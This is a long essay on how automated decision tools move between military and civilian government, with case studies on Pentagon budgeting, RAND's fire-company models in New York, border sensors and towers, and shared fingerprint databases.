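# How automated decision practices move from military use into civilian government

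## What counts as migration, and what would show it

Around 1970, the US Immigration and Naturalization Service set up an electronic fence of ground sensors, infrared sensors and radio towers on the border with Mexico. The Defense Department had developed the system for the Vietnam War, where the Air Force wanted to track enemy forces crossing between North and South. Jefferson (2022) describes the episode in *Information Technology, Surveillance, and Race in the US*, drawing on research by Iván Chaar-López.

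Police forces, border agencies and benefit offices have adopted many other tools from armed forces and intelligence services. Some tools have moved in the opposite direction, and many in civilian use have no military origin. Scholars disagree about how often such transfers happen and what drives them. Another question is whether a society that accepts automated judgement in war or intelligence work becomes more willing to accept it in policing or welfare.

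### Automated decisions, risk scores and human approval

An automated decision practice is a routine in which software selects, ranks, scores or flags people, places or cases, and officials act on the output. The border fence fits this definition because the system flagged a place where something had moved, and officers decided what to do about it. The routine matters as much as the software, so a list of names that an analyst reads for background is a different practice from the same list used to trigger a home visit. Tear gas and helicopters fall outside the definition, although much of the scholarship on military influence over the police concerns such equipment.

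Many of these practices rely on a risk score, a number or rank that estimates how likely a person, place or claim is to be a problem. A score can measure something other than its label suggests. Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms* describes an algorithm, analysed by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, that estimated patients' health needs from the cost of their care. Less money was spent on Black patients, so they received lower scores than equally sick white patients, even though the algorithm had no variable for race. An agency that adopts a score also adopts any such substitution, even if nobody there knows about it. Using the score in a new setting can add further errors. *Blurring the Line*, by the campaigning group Privacy International, uses the term "bias in use" for what happens when officials bring their own interpretations to a system not designed for their work.

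When a system has a human in the loop, a person must approve its output before it takes effect. Kornweitz discusses a proposal by the legal scholars Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou that police prediction systems pause whenever a new use may conflict with the purpose of the data, and wait for a person to clear the case. Kornweitz objects that a pause can itself harm people, such as someone who cannot get a document until the processing finishes. A person who approves everything would also satisfy the requirement for human approval.

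### Four things that can move

Migration is the reuse in civilian government of a product (such as the border fence), method, dataset or group of staff from military or intelligence work. Privacy International's *What is Militarisation of Tech?* distinguishes between military equipment adapted for law enforcement, military equipment that police use unchanged, and operations in which soldiers take part. Separating adapted from unchanged equipment is useful because an unchanged tool still has the thresholds and categories that suited a battlefield.

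A military method can move into civilian government without any purchase if someone who has seen it used copies it. August Vollmer, who led the police of Berkeley, California, in the early twentieth century, told officers to use "military science", according to an essay on the history site Bunk. The essay treats the pin map, on which police mark where crimes happen, as part of the same import from colonial warfare.

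Data can move while the tools and staff stay where they are. Privacy International's *How Data Drives the Militarisation of Tech* notes that the US military regularly bought location records that brokers had collected through phone apps, including a Muslim prayer app with over 98 million downloads. Those records went from civilian life to the armed forces. In Jefferson's account, California's gang database holds information on suspects, their friends and their families, and helps border agents, counter-terrorism officers and local police run joint operations.

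The last category is people and money. From the 1960s to the mid-1970s, the US government's Office of Public Safety advised and equipped police forces in more than 50 countries as part of its campaign against insurgency. The historian Stuart Schrader, whose book *Badges Without Borders* (2019) is discussed in *Roundtable Review 14-8* (Nisa, Agee and colleagues, 2023), argues that the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration, a domestic agency, copied the office's structure. From 1968, this agency gave American police departments expertise, hardware and funds. Several people from the overseas office worked with the agency, from its conception to its daily operations.

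### A scale of evidence

Claims of migration rest on very different kinds of record, and a common scale makes them comparable.

| Level of evidence | What the record shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same product under contract | A civilian agency bought, borrowed or received a tool that a military or intelligence body had built, funded or used | Whether officials relied on it, and for which decisions |
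| Same researchers or funding | The makers of a civilian tool had done related military work, or a military sponsor paid for the research | How much of the military work survived in the civilian tool |
| Same method | A civilian tool rests on a technique with an earlier military use, and a document or witness connects the two | Whether the makers would have found the technique anyway |
| Mere resemblance | Two tools look alike or work alike | Whether any connection exists |

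A documented path is a migration established by records such as contracts, grants, patents or testimony. Resemblance alone is not enough. For example, police departments began adopting computer-assisted dispatch software in the 1960s to send out patrol cars. Jefferson writes that its promoters intended it to make departments work more like military units. That is evidence of what the promoters admired, but it does not show that any army supplied the software, so on this description alone it stays on the bottom row.

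The scale grades how sure one can be of a connection, but a connection can be certain and still small. Christopher Agee, a historian of policing, makes this point against Schrader in the roundtable by comparing federal funding with police budgets. The federal agency's contribution to the Los Angeles police's SWAT team, a squad with military-style weapons and training, came to thousandths of one per cent of the department's budget. In Philadelphia, federal grants made up less than 3 per cent of police spending at their peak between 1974 and 1979, and never more than 1.1 per cent from 1980 to 1995. Schrader accepts these figures and replies that the agency's influence lay in the expertise and the people it passed on. That may well be right, but such influence is much harder to measure than a grant, and a claim that depends on it needs evidence of what those people changed.

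### The boomerang thesis

The best-known theory of why migration happens is the boomerang effect, the thesis that methods of control a state uses abroad are later used on its own population. It began as a moral argument. In *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950), the Martinican poet and politician Aimé Césaire wrote that every act of torture Europeans tolerated in the colonies helped to brutalise Europe, until the middle classes woke to "a terrific boomerang effect" ("reverse shock" in another English version) and found the Gestapo at work among them. Césaire was writing more about what violence does to the conscience of those who permit it than about the transfer of techniques.

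Hannah Arendt applied the idea to institutions in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), arguing that imperial rule had tried out racial doctrine and government by bureaucratic decree, and that both were then available in Europe. Michel Foucault generalized it to techniques of power in a lecture in Paris on 4 February 1976. In *Foucault’s boomerang*, published by openDemocracy, the geographer Stephen Graham starts from that lecture and extends the claim to present-day cities, where he sees security doctrines circulating between the global North and South. More recently, *Imperial Boomerangs*, by Grabert, Kotzur and Salehi, groups the boomerangs described in this literature into those of governing, of material things, and of imperial ways of seeing oneself and others. Automated decision practices belong mainly to the first two groups.

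The economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall describe the most explicit mechanism in *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018). A government that intervenes abroad escapes many of the limits that courts and voters impose at home, so it can experiment more easily with controlling people there. Planning the intervention also concentrates power in central government. Veterans and officials then come home with skills that domestic employers will pay for, and as they rise, they change how their new organisations work. Equipment developed for the intervention also lowers the cost of doing the same thing at home.

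Coyne and Hall argue that methods of control used abroad come home only under certain conditions. King Leopold's agents ruled the Congo by mutilation and murder, but those methods did not come back to Belgium, where everyone would have seen them and few would have tolerated them. Surveillance is easier to import because citizens notice it less. If the theory is correct, databases and sensors should come home more readily than open brutality, use abroad should precede use at home, and identifiable people or equipment should connect the two. Reversals should be possible but rare and difficult. Coyne and Hall also allow that the effect may take decades to appear and that some interventions may produce hardly any. Given these allowances, almost no single case could disprove the theory, so the quality of the record in each case matters a great deal.

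The main objection is that civilian policing has its own history of control and invention. Jefferson's survey offers many examples. American slaveholders kept detailed personal records of the people they enslaved and required those who left the plantation to carry identity papers. After the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882, immigration officials compiled files to judge the "fitness" of Chinese arrivals. Towards the end of the century, officials began to catalogue immigrants and Black migrants with electromechanical tabulating machines. When arrests soared in the 1980s, courts and prisons bought information systems largely because they had more paperwork than they could handle. A historian who looked only for the military origins of a modern police database would miss this history.

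Some critics accept the influence of war and empire but reject the image of a boomerang. Richard Nisa, introducing the roundtable, describes Schrader's history in *Badges Without Borders* as "far from a single out-and-back path" and prefers the image of a double helix: American officials fought crime at home and insurgency abroad as one project, and ideas passed both ways. Morefield (2020), in *Beyond boomerang*, draws much the same lesson from the book. Schrader's history supports the view that foreign and domestic policing shaped each other, but it undercuts the simplest version of the boomerang thesis. Other scholars still emphasise empire. *Imperialism abroad, policing at home fundamentally connected, says researcher* (Steimer, 2023) is about *Policing Empires*, in which the sociologist Julian Go traces the militarised policing of Britain and the United States to imperial rule.

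A more radical criticism denies that there was ever a purely civilian police for military methods to enter. *On the Critique of Paramilitarism* argues that police have used military tactics and equipment throughout American history, and that the distinction between police and military is rhetorical and helps legitimize both. Leander (2024), in *Militarization matters rhetorical resonances and market militarism*, shares some of this concern but would keep the word "militarization" because it is still useful for analysis and politics. It is hard to trace particular tools without distinguishing military from civilian institutions. An air force and an immigration service have separate budgets and legal powers, even if their habits overlap, and researchers can check whether there is a contract between them.

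Timing is also a difficulty. Schrader treats the Los Angeles SWAT team of 1969 as the moment when counterinsurgency doctrine entered domestic policing, and connects it to the "broken windows" policing of the 1990s, which concentrated on minor disorder. Agee asks why it took nearly thirty years to get from one to the other. He points mostly to local causes: budgets shrank, police unions blocked reorganisation, and police chiefs first had to build coalitions of downtown elites and neighbourhood activists. Schrader replies that where an idea came from is a separate question from when somebody applied it. Both can be right, since an account of an idea's origins does not by itself explain its adoption.

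### Function creep

Function creep is the gradual expansion of a system's use beyond the purpose that officials approved. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analysed it. He defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step looks so small that nobody stops to decide whether to take it, but together the steps produce a different kind of system, which people could reasonably have argued about. Kornweitz gives the example of an entry system for company premises that is later used to track attendance, and then to check whether workers are wearing face masks.

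Function creep and the boomerang effect lead to different expectations. Creep requires neither war nor foreign territory. It should appear wherever one organisation holds data that another would find useful, and it should occur equally in either direction between military and civilian use. When a police force openly buys a military tool under a new contract, that is migration but not creep, because somebody made a visible decision. A welfare database that slowly becomes a police resource is an example of creep without any military involvement. Migration can also be followed by creep, when a tool arrives from the army for one stated purpose and is later used for others.

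Kornweitz thinks the usual account makes function creep look too exceptional, because engineers build these systems to be adaptable and repurposing is how they normally operate. Police and intelligence agencies have mandates broad enough to override the rule in European Union data protection law that later uses of personal data must be compatible with the original purpose. Kornweitz's argument is a fair reason not to be surprised by repurposing, but a tendency common to all systems cannot explain why one spread through a whole government and another stopped at its first use.

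### Adoption, acceptance and prediction

An agency adopts a tool when it starts using it. The public accepts a tool when people who know about it approve of it or at least tolerate it. Contracts and audits are evidence of adoption, while surveys, votes and protests are evidence of whether the public accepts the tool. Adoption and acceptance often don't occur together. Coyne and Hall's mechanism works best when citizens cannot see what the state has imported, which would be adoption with little or no acceptance. People can also resist a tool before it does anything. When the World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data-analysis firm with intelligence clients, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared reprisals, although the programme said the firm had no access to recipients' personal data.

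Anyone who claims that acceptance in one domain predicts acceptance in another must therefore say whether they mean governments that adopt a practice or people who approve of it. Either claim requires three things, of which correlation is the easiest to show. The share who accept the civilian use must be larger among those who accept the military use than among those who reject it. That is, P(C | M) > P(C | not M), where M is acceptance of the military use and C is acceptance of the civilian use.

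To count as migration, the military use must also come before the civilian one. Privacy International reports that Clearview AI sold face recognition to police before it offered the software to Ukraine's defence ministry in 2022. A table listing only the uses that existed by the end of 2022 would show military and civilian adoption together, but not that the civilian use came first. One-time surveys have the same weakness.

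The remaining requirement, excluding common causes, is the hardest to meet. In a hypothetical set of 100 countries, half are rich and half are poor. Among the rich, 80 per cent adopt a military system and 80 per cent a civilian one; among the poor, 20 per cent adopt each. Within each group, the two decisions are independent. Of the 50 countries with the military system, 34 also have the civilian one, compared with 16 of the 50 without it. This large correlation is entirely due to wealth. Among individuals, a general liking for technology could likewise produce a correlation by leading people to say yes to both uses. The test is whether the gap persists among countries or people who are alike in the suspected cause, Z, so that P(C | M, Z) > P(C | not M, Z).

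For forecasting alone, a correlation in the right order would be enough, whatever its cause. Most people who make the claim mean something stronger, that approval in one domain helps cause approval in the other. That claim fails if the correlation disappears once a third factor, Z, is held fixed. Evidence about governments also can't replace evidence about people. Countries that buy military AI might also buy more civilian AI even if, within each country, citizens who favour the first are no more likely than others to favour the second.

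## Pentagon systems analysis in Washington and New York, 1961 to 1975

When Robert McNamara became US Secretary of Defense in 1961, the Army, Navy and Air Force still planned their spending largely separately, one budget year at a time. McNamara's staff replaced this arrangement with what became the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, or PPBS. One of its main designers, Charles Hitch, came from the RAND Corporation, a think tank that grew out of research for the Air Force in the Second World War. By the end of the decade, President Lyndon Johnson had ordered civilian departments to budget in the same way, and RAND had opened an office in New York to study the city's fire engines and patrol cars. New York also adopted the method and hired some of the people who had used it.

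### The Pentagon's budget, step by step

The Pentagon divided the work into three phases, according to *Performance Budgeting*, a 1997 history by GAO, Congress's audit agency. First, staff reviewed what the armed forces would need. They then drew up programmes to meet those needs and projected them several years ahead. This work went on all year and produced a five-year plan for the whole defence establishment. Finally, staff turned the coming year's portion of the plan into a budget request.

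The advantage of PPBS was that it grouped spending by purpose. Submarine-launched missiles belonged to the Navy and long-range bombers to the Air Force, but both existed to deter a nuclear attack. Once analysts put them under one heading, with several years of costs, the Secretary could ask which did more for the money. PPBS made a calculated comparison of options a normal part of an official's decision, but it was not an automated decision practice in the full sense because no software made the choice.

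### Johnson's order and its withdrawal

Johnson announced the extension to cabinet members and agency heads over breakfast on 25 August 1965. In *Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads* (1965), he listed its aims as identifying national goals, choosing the most urgent, finding the cheapest effective way to reach them, costing programmes beyond the next year, and measuring results. He also warned that "no system, no matter how refined, can make decisions for you". In it he credited the budget director's experts and did not mention the Defense Department, but GAO lists the system's good reputation in the Defense Department among the reasons for extending it.

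On 12 October the Bureau of the Budget required 22 departments and agencies to adopt PPBS and encouraged 17 smaller ones to follow. Each had ten days to name a responsible official, another twenty to sketch its broad programme categories, and until 1 February 1966 to approve a final structure. The Pentagon had taken ten years to build its own programme structure. An education agency, for example, might have secondary education as a category, vocational courses as a subcategory, and teachers and books as the elements inside it. Each agency then had to set out several years of objectives and compare the costs and effects of alternative programmes. Held (1966) reported in *PPBS comes to Washington* that civilian departments were already using the new system in May 1966 to submit rough spending plans.

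PPBS ran alongside the old budget system. Congress kept voting money by the existing accounts, and the Bureau assured agencies that PPBS would not change the form of their requests. Staff therefore prepared two sets of figures, and from July 1967 they also had to produce a "crosswalk" to reconcile them. Johnson complained in November 1966 that too many agencies had been slow, and that their heads were not using the results for major decisions. Agencies created almost 900 posts for the work and sent more than 4,500 people on training courses. The Nixon administration formally dropped the requirement in 1971, which GAO says drew "remarkably little comment".

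Participants blamed the rushed timetable, and some added that neither the agencies nor the Bureau had the skills. Others pointed to the difficulty of measurement, because a department that gave grants to states and cities had little control over what the money achieved and could not easily connect its spending to results. Members of Congress objected that they could not see the documents behind the comparisons. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, the best-known critic, argued in the late 1960s that nobody knew how to do programme budgeting. He thought it required predictions that no analyst could make, and that it treated budgeting as a calculation when it was really a bargain among people with different aims.

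If haste was the main fault, a slower start might have saved the system, whereas Wildavsky's argument implies that more time would have made little difference. The Pentagon's experience is limited evidence against the strongest form of his view. McNamara had authority over all the services, and they shared a broad mission. No equivalent official in civilian government could rank a hospital against a school and enforce the ranking.

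Defenders replied that PPBS had not really ended. Havens (1977), in *Looking Back at PPBS*, drew on ten years in the federal budget office to distinguish the paperwork from the idea behind it. Havens conceded most criticisms of the paperwork, including that the PPBS staff had shut out the ordinary budget officials, who understood how money was allocated. After the instructions lapsed, those officials began to ask routinely for costs, benefits and effects in later years. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 also required projections five years ahead. This is a good argument that PPBS had a lasting effect, but weaker evidence that a military practice survived, because Havens traces the underlying idea to John Stuart Mill, and officials could have reached it without the Pentagon.

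The Pentagon itself has kept the system for sixty years, later adding "execution" to the name. Lofgren (2022), in *Pathways to Defense Budget Reform*, calls it the most powerful set of incentives in defence buying, but complains that its multi-year plans slow the adoption of new technology.

### RAND goes to the fire department

New York City brought in systems analysis by contract. Frederick Hayes, budget director to Mayor John Lindsay, wanted a RAND-like institute to work on the city's problems and asked the Ford Foundation to fund it. When that failed, he went to RAND, which was looking for work outside defence, and the New York City-RAND Institute opened in 1968. Green and Kolesar (2004) describe these events in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*. Kolesar worked on the institute's fire project, so this is an insider's account, though a fairly candid one.

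Alarms to the fire department rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the number of fire companies, the crews that staff an engine or ladder truck, hardly changed. Some companies answered more than 8,000 alarms a year. RAND first staffed the project mainly with military systems analysts from its California headquarters, then recruited management scientists from Columbia University. The analysts found almost no earlier research to build on. They went to fires, slept in firehouses and spent months repairing five years of punch-card records that nobody had analysed. They also wrote a computer simulation of firefighting, because testing new arrangements on real fires would have been dangerous. The project's staff and contract are documented links from military research to city government, but the analysts had to develop most of the models in New York.

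### The square-root law

Kolesar had studied under B. O. Koopman, a mathematician whose laws of search had improved the hunt for submarines in the Second World War, and wondered whether fire protection had a simple law too. Edward Blum, the project's leader, answered at once that distance goes with the square root of area. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, checked the relation against theory, simulation and measurements. In symbols:

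D = c × √(A ÷ n)

Here D is the average distance a responding company travels, A is the area of the district, n is the number of companies, and c is a constant that depends on the street pattern and where the firehouses are. If firehouses are placed at random and engines follow a right-angled street grid, c is √(π ÷ 8), or about 0.63. With ten companies in 20 square miles, the average distance is 0.63 × √2, or about 0.89 mile. With eight companies it is 0.63 × √2.5, or about 1.00 mile, so cutting a fifth of the companies lengthens the average trip by only 12 per cent.

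Closing a company adds the least travel distance where companies are already close together. In a district of 20 square miles, going from twenty companies to nineteen adds about 0.02 mile to the average trip, while going from five to four adds about 0.15 mile. An analyst who must close companies and add as little distance as possible will therefore tend to close them in crowded districts.

Heavy workloads have the opposite effect. *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times*, another product of this research, replaces n with the average number of engines not already out on a call. Suppose a district with ten engines gets four alarms an hour, and each alarm uses half an hour of engine time. Two engines are then busy on average, and the expected distance is already 1.00 mile. Closing two companies there raises it to about 1.15 miles, a larger increase than in a quiet district of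 the same size. In a crowded area with frequent fires, like the South Bronx, the result depended on how fully the analyst counted the workload.

The team also had to convert travel distances into travel times. Firefighters resisted the timing experiments, and some threw the stopwatches against firehouse walls. *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* describes the resulting model, in which an engine accelerates over a short trip and cruises on a longer one. Traffic and the hour of day appeared to have only minor effects on average speed. The largest assumption was that travel time could serve as a proxy for protection from fire. A RAND study, *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), compared distance with damage in 115,000 building fires and estimated that 3 to 7 per cent were already serious when the first company set out. Those fires dated from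 1968 to 1970, so they can't show what happened after the closures.

### What the city closed, and who decided

In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and permanently moved seven others, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*. It also began sending fewer units to some alarms in high-fire areas. The mayor's office demanded more closures as the city entered its budget crisis in 1974. By 1978, by Green and Kolesar's count, the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies.

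The mayor's office, not the models, decided how many fire companies the city could do without. A formula also could not decide what counted as fair. One later model explicitly left that choice to managers, with a setting that let them trade off the shortest average travel time for the whole city against equal travel times across its districts.

An account apparently by the journalist Joe Flood, quoted on the discussion page *Why the Bronx Burned in the 1970s*, describes how the department chose which fire companies to close. Staff listed companies that made the fewest runs and whose closure would add least to predicted response time. Senior chiefs then removed any that mattered for reasons not in the data, such as a nearby hospital, and substituted others.

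Politicians made further changes. Segregation by Design's *The Bronx*, a web history, reports that RAND recommended 13 closures in that borough and a few elsewhere. It says officials used the report to justify closures in the Bronx and Harlem but ignored it in wealthier neighbourhoods, and in several cases intervened to save stations. RAND's analysts had also noticed early on that the city kept the same number of companies on duty all day, although fires peaked in the evening. They proposed several ways to match staffing to demand, but the firefighters' union defeated them all. The city carried out the part of the analysis that saved money and left out changes that might have put more crews on duty when fires were most common.

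### Did the closures burn the Bronx?

The epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who obtained RAND's fire reports in 1973, make the most serious charge. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, an extract from their 1998 book, argue that the cuts set off an epidemic of building fires. In their account, fire spread through poor housing like a contagious disease and fed a related epidemic of landlords abandoning their buildings. Flood made a version of the charge in the book *The Fires*, whose subtitle attributes the city's destruction to a computer formula and good intentions.

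The Wallaces also see a political purpose. They show that the institute sent fire alarm data to Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon. Moynihan used the figures in a January 1970 memo that treated fires in slums as a sign of social pathology and recommended "benign neglect" of the issue of race. They connect this to "planned shrinkage", the withdrawal of services from declining districts, which the city's housing chief Roger Starr urged in 1976. The correspondence shows that RAND's data had political uses beyond fire dispatch, but not that Moynihan or Starr chose which firehouses to close. The passages of the memo that the Wallaces reprint do not propose closing any, and Starr's proposal came after the first waves of closures.

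The Wallaces objected that the models used the wrong measure, travel time, according to *Fire Department Performance Management*, an article on the website of a fire officers' union. They wanted the city to judge its fire service by deaths, injuries, property damage and crew workload. They also said that RAND had validated its formulas only against its own simulation, and that almost every practical measure of firefighting worsened after the cuts. In *Rand-HUD Fire Models*, published in the journal *Management Science*, Wallace and Wallace (1980) questioned the team's "professional responsibility and competence". The modellers replied in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* that the allegations were old, and that the paper the Wallaces claimed to be criticising was merely a pretext.

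The modellers' better defence is that the mayor would have closed companies anyway, and that the analysis picked the ones whose closure seemed likely to do the least harm. They had also tested the distance law against measurements, and the travel-time formula later held up in other cities. Kolesar's 2012 retrospective, *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation*, cites a list of alleged errors in Flood's book. But an accurate forecast of travel time does not answer the Wallaces' main objection that a few extra minutes, or a second fire while the nearest crew was out, could lead to the loss of a whole building and then its neighbours.

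The cuts did not start the rise in fires, but they may well have made it worse. Alarms had nearly doubled before the city closed any fire companies, and the Wallaces themselves describe a sudden worsening in 1968, the year a labour arbitration forced the city to open 16 extra companies in poor districts. Poverty, abandonment and the budget crisis were damaging the same districts at the same time, so comparing figures from before and after the closures cannot isolate the closures' effect. A better test would compare districts that lost companies with equally poor and fire-prone ones that kept them.

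### The parallel route into policing

Police departments got much the same kind of analysis through the Crime Commission that Johnson set up in 1965, which reported in 1967. Alfred Blumstein of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit adviser to the Pentagon, chaired its science and technology task force. Green and Kolesar write that only a small part of the task force's work dealt with police operations, but that it launched the career of Richard Larson, then a graduate student at MIT. Larson later studied New York's emergency dispatching for RAND and published a version of the square-root law for patrol cars in 1972. He had also come to the subject through a defence institute, but the law evidently did not depend on Koopman's submarine research.

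New York's police were much less receptive to RAND than its firefighters were. The fire chief treated the analysts as allies who could advance his own plans. The police department was facing corruption scandals and anger over brutality, and it associated RAND with a mayor who had tried to impose civilian review of complaints. It stopped funding the project after a year. A revived project in 1974 proposed new shifts to match the hours when people called for help, but senior commanders never seriously considered them, and the police union won a court challenge.

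One police model, the Patrol Car Allocation Model, did succeed. It used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to estimate how long callers would wait and how many cars each precinct needed on each shift. It dealt with expected calls, unlike later software that forecasts where crimes will happen. Police commanders had wanted a method they could defend to outsiders, and they used this one to decide where to cut patrols during the budget crisis. The federal housing department paid to spread it, and more than 40 American police departments obtained it. Most places that used it checked it against their own data first.

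The institute closed in September 1975, having never built support outside the mayor's office. By then the fire department had created its own operations research division to keep using the models, and its dispatchers were using a RAND program to help decide how to move companies around the city to cover gaps. Johnson ordered 22 agencies to adopt the Pentagon's budget system, and Lindsay hired RAND without consulting the departments it would study, but neither decision was enough to make the work last. It continued where department officials wanted it for their own purposes, which in New York included defending closures in court.

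## Tools that moved in both directions between military and civilian agencies

Some sensors from the McNamara Line, a planned barrier of strongpoints and sensors across Vietnam, went into the electronic fence on the Mexican border. The line was named after Robert McNamara, whose budget system also spread to civilian departments. Automatic licence-plate readers were invented by a British police research branch in the 1970s, but accounts of such transfers usually describe only movement from military to civilian agencies. Reason's *Federal Grants Brought the Equipment of the War on Terror Home* lists the readers among equipment that migrated from the war on terror to small-town police departments, and cites an estimate that the Pentagon gave those departments at least $1.6 billion in surplus goods after September 2001. Surveillance towers, fingerprint databases and risk scores for prisoners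 also have mixed military and civilian histories.

### Ground sensors on the Mexican border

In the late 1960s, in an operation called Igloo White, US aircraft dropped sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos. Some sensors detected vibrations from footsteps and wheels, and others had microphones that let technicians listen to voices and engines. Aircraft relayed the signals to computers at a base in Thailand, where analysts worked out where trucks were heading and called in air strikes. The technology site Gizmodo calls Igloo White the first real-time, computer-driven surveillance programme and an expensive failure. The military never built strongpoints as planned, but it used the sensors to guard bases and patrols.

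The sensors became tougher during the war, and GAO found that their unit costs generally fell between 1968 and 1970. It also found that the daily cost of keeping one type in the ground fell by 47 per cent. This fits Coyne and Hall's argument that intervention abroad lowers the cost of control at home, but these were the military's costs, and the immigration service may have paid a different amount.

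The fence started as 177 ground sensors along one stretch of California, linked by radio to magnetic-tape computers, according to 1440's *How the US first installed an electronic fence along the southern border*. According to *Sensing Intruders* (Chaar-López, 2019), federal officials blamed the end of the Bracero programme, which had brought in Mexican farm workers legally, and the 1965 immigration act for what they called a "silent" and "invisible invasion". They took ideas for organising border enforcement from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The Border Patrol therefore received both the military's equipment and a description of migration that made such equipment seem necessary. This case gets the strongest grade on the evidence scale because a civilian agency used the same product as the military.

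The practice was still in use in 1986, when the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Gadgets Join 'War' on Mexican Border* described control-room operators monitoring hundreds of buried sensors and radioing agents about "hits". Officials told the newspaper that the equipment saved manpower, though the Border Patrol was then undergoing the largest staff increase in its history.

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2005 that more than 90 per cent of responses to sensor alerts found a cause other than illegal crossing, such as animals or local traffic. On the southwest border, only 2 per cent of alerts led to an arrest. Location was part of the problem, because a seismic sensor responds to ranchers and cows as well as migrants. If 50 people and animals pass a sensor in a night and two of them are migrants, a sensor that detects all 50 will send 48 false alarms.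 On a wartime supply trail, where much more of the traffic is hostile, a far larger share of the same sensor's alerts would be correct, so a civilian agency that borrows it can't assume it will be as accurate as it was in war.

Manufacturers still sell to both military and civilian markets. A survey by DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, describes a military-grade seismic sensor that its maker has upgraded for border protection and commercial security.

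### Towers that served the border before the bases

Anduril, a defence technology company founded in 2017, sells a newer system for reducing false alarms. Its Sentry Towers carry cameras and other sensors, and software identifies people and vehicles before alerting an officer. If the software works well, officers no longer have to drive out to check alerts caused by animals such as cows. The border agency had the towers before army bases did.

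Customs and Border Protection (CBP) tested four Anduril towers near San Diego in early 2018, according to Nextgov's *CBP taps Anduril for virtual border sentinel system* (2020). Before that pilot, Anduril had run an unofficial trial on private land near El Paso, which The Daily Beast says it coordinated with the Texas congressman Will Hurd. 404 Media describes the border pilot as the towers' original deployment. The Marine Corps tested Anduril's drones in 2018 but did not contract for its towers until 2019. An official photograph by Brownlee (2020), in *Anduril*, shows a company employee connecting a tower to a network at the Marine base at Twentynine Palms, California, in January 2020. Popular Science's *A Texas town approved an AI-powered sentry tower for border security* reports that the Marines use the towers to guard bases.

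Anduril's towers are a well-documented transfer from a civilian agency to the military, by the standard used for the ground sensors. They are less clearly a civilian invention, because Anduril set out to sell to armed forces and the border agency was an early customer. Border work may still have shaped what the Marines received. HSToday's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Set to Purchase 200 Extended Range Sentry*, repeating the company's wording, says Anduril adapted the towers "in lockstep with CBP". In 2020, FedScoop's *CBP more than doubling autonomous sentry towers along Southwest border* suggested that the Pentagon might use the same software against drones that scout its bases.

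CBP had 60 towers in mid-2020 and planned to have 200. It has since deployed more than 350, and in December 2025 it ordered over 200 longer-range ones for $363 million, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers*. Anduril says the existing towers have identified hundreds of thousands of crossings. That figure leaves out false alerts and missed crossings, so it can't show whether the towers have solved the problem the inspector general found in 2005.

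### Fingerprints from the FBI to Iraq and back

Military biometrics, the identification of people by physical traits, began with a police model. In 1999, the FBI opened a national computer system for searching fingerprints. In 2004, the Pentagon built its own Automated Biometric Identification System, modelled on the FBI's and housed near it in West Virginia. That February, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered units to record detainees' fingerprints to the FBI's standard, so that each system could search the other's records. That order justifies the grade "same method", and the method moved from police to soldiers.

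An earlier case had already shown that shared records could help identify a detainee. In August 2001, an immigration inspector at Orlando airport turned away a Saudi man, Mohammed al-Qahtani. The following year, a fingerprint match with the record of that encounter identified him among the prisoners at Guantánamo, and investigators concluded that he had come to Orlando to join the September 11 hijackers.

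In Iraq and Afghanistan, soldiers carried handheld scanners that recorded fingerprints, irises and faces. At a checkpoint or during a raid, the scanner checked a person against a watchlist stored on the device. An entry on the list could include an instruction to detain or question the person. Units later sent the new records to the central database, where the records could be compared with the whole collection and with fingerprints from bomb fragments. This was fully an automated decision practice, unlike the Pentagon's budget system.

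More than 1.1 million people were recorded in Afghanistan between 2004 and 2011, according to Pentagon figures that Congress's auditors published in 2012. The scans identified about 3,000 known enemy combatants, or roughly one person in 370. Those identifications may have mattered a great deal to soldiers on patrol, but most of the people on file had no known connection to the insurgency.

The Pentagon shares these wartime records with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers can check visa applicants, refugees and travellers against them. Early checks were patchy. The United States admitted Waad Alwan, an Iraqi, as a refugee in 2009, although his fingerprints were on part of a roadside bomb that US forces had recovered years before. The FBI made the match only after it had begun to investigate him in Kentucky. Supporters of data sharing can fairly cite his case as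 a reason to search military records more thoroughly, but a traveller flagged because of a wartime file may have no way to see or contest an entry that a soldier made at a checkpoint years earlier.

In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers began scanning faces inside the country with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a photograph taken in the street with government records, including pictures that border officers take of travellers. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that they treat a match as definitive, even when a birth certificate contradicts it. If so, the officer's review does little to correct the software's mistakes. Illinois and Chicago challenged the scans in a lawsuit in January 2026, alleging that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times.

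ICE's app closely resembles the soldiers' scanners, but its photographs come largely from civilian border control. Face recognition in general has a better-documented military connection, because a Pentagon counter-drug office funded an influential research programme on it in the 1990s. The general technique is therefore graded "same researchers or funding", but this history does not connect ICE's app to the checkpoints in Kandahar.

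### Risk scores for wartime detention

Civilian officials have scored prisoners for about a century. In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled in Illinois and proposed rating prisoners on 21 factors that seemed to distinguish those who kept the terms of their parole from those who broke them. American courts and prisons now use computerised methods developed from this one to help decide on bail, sentences and release.

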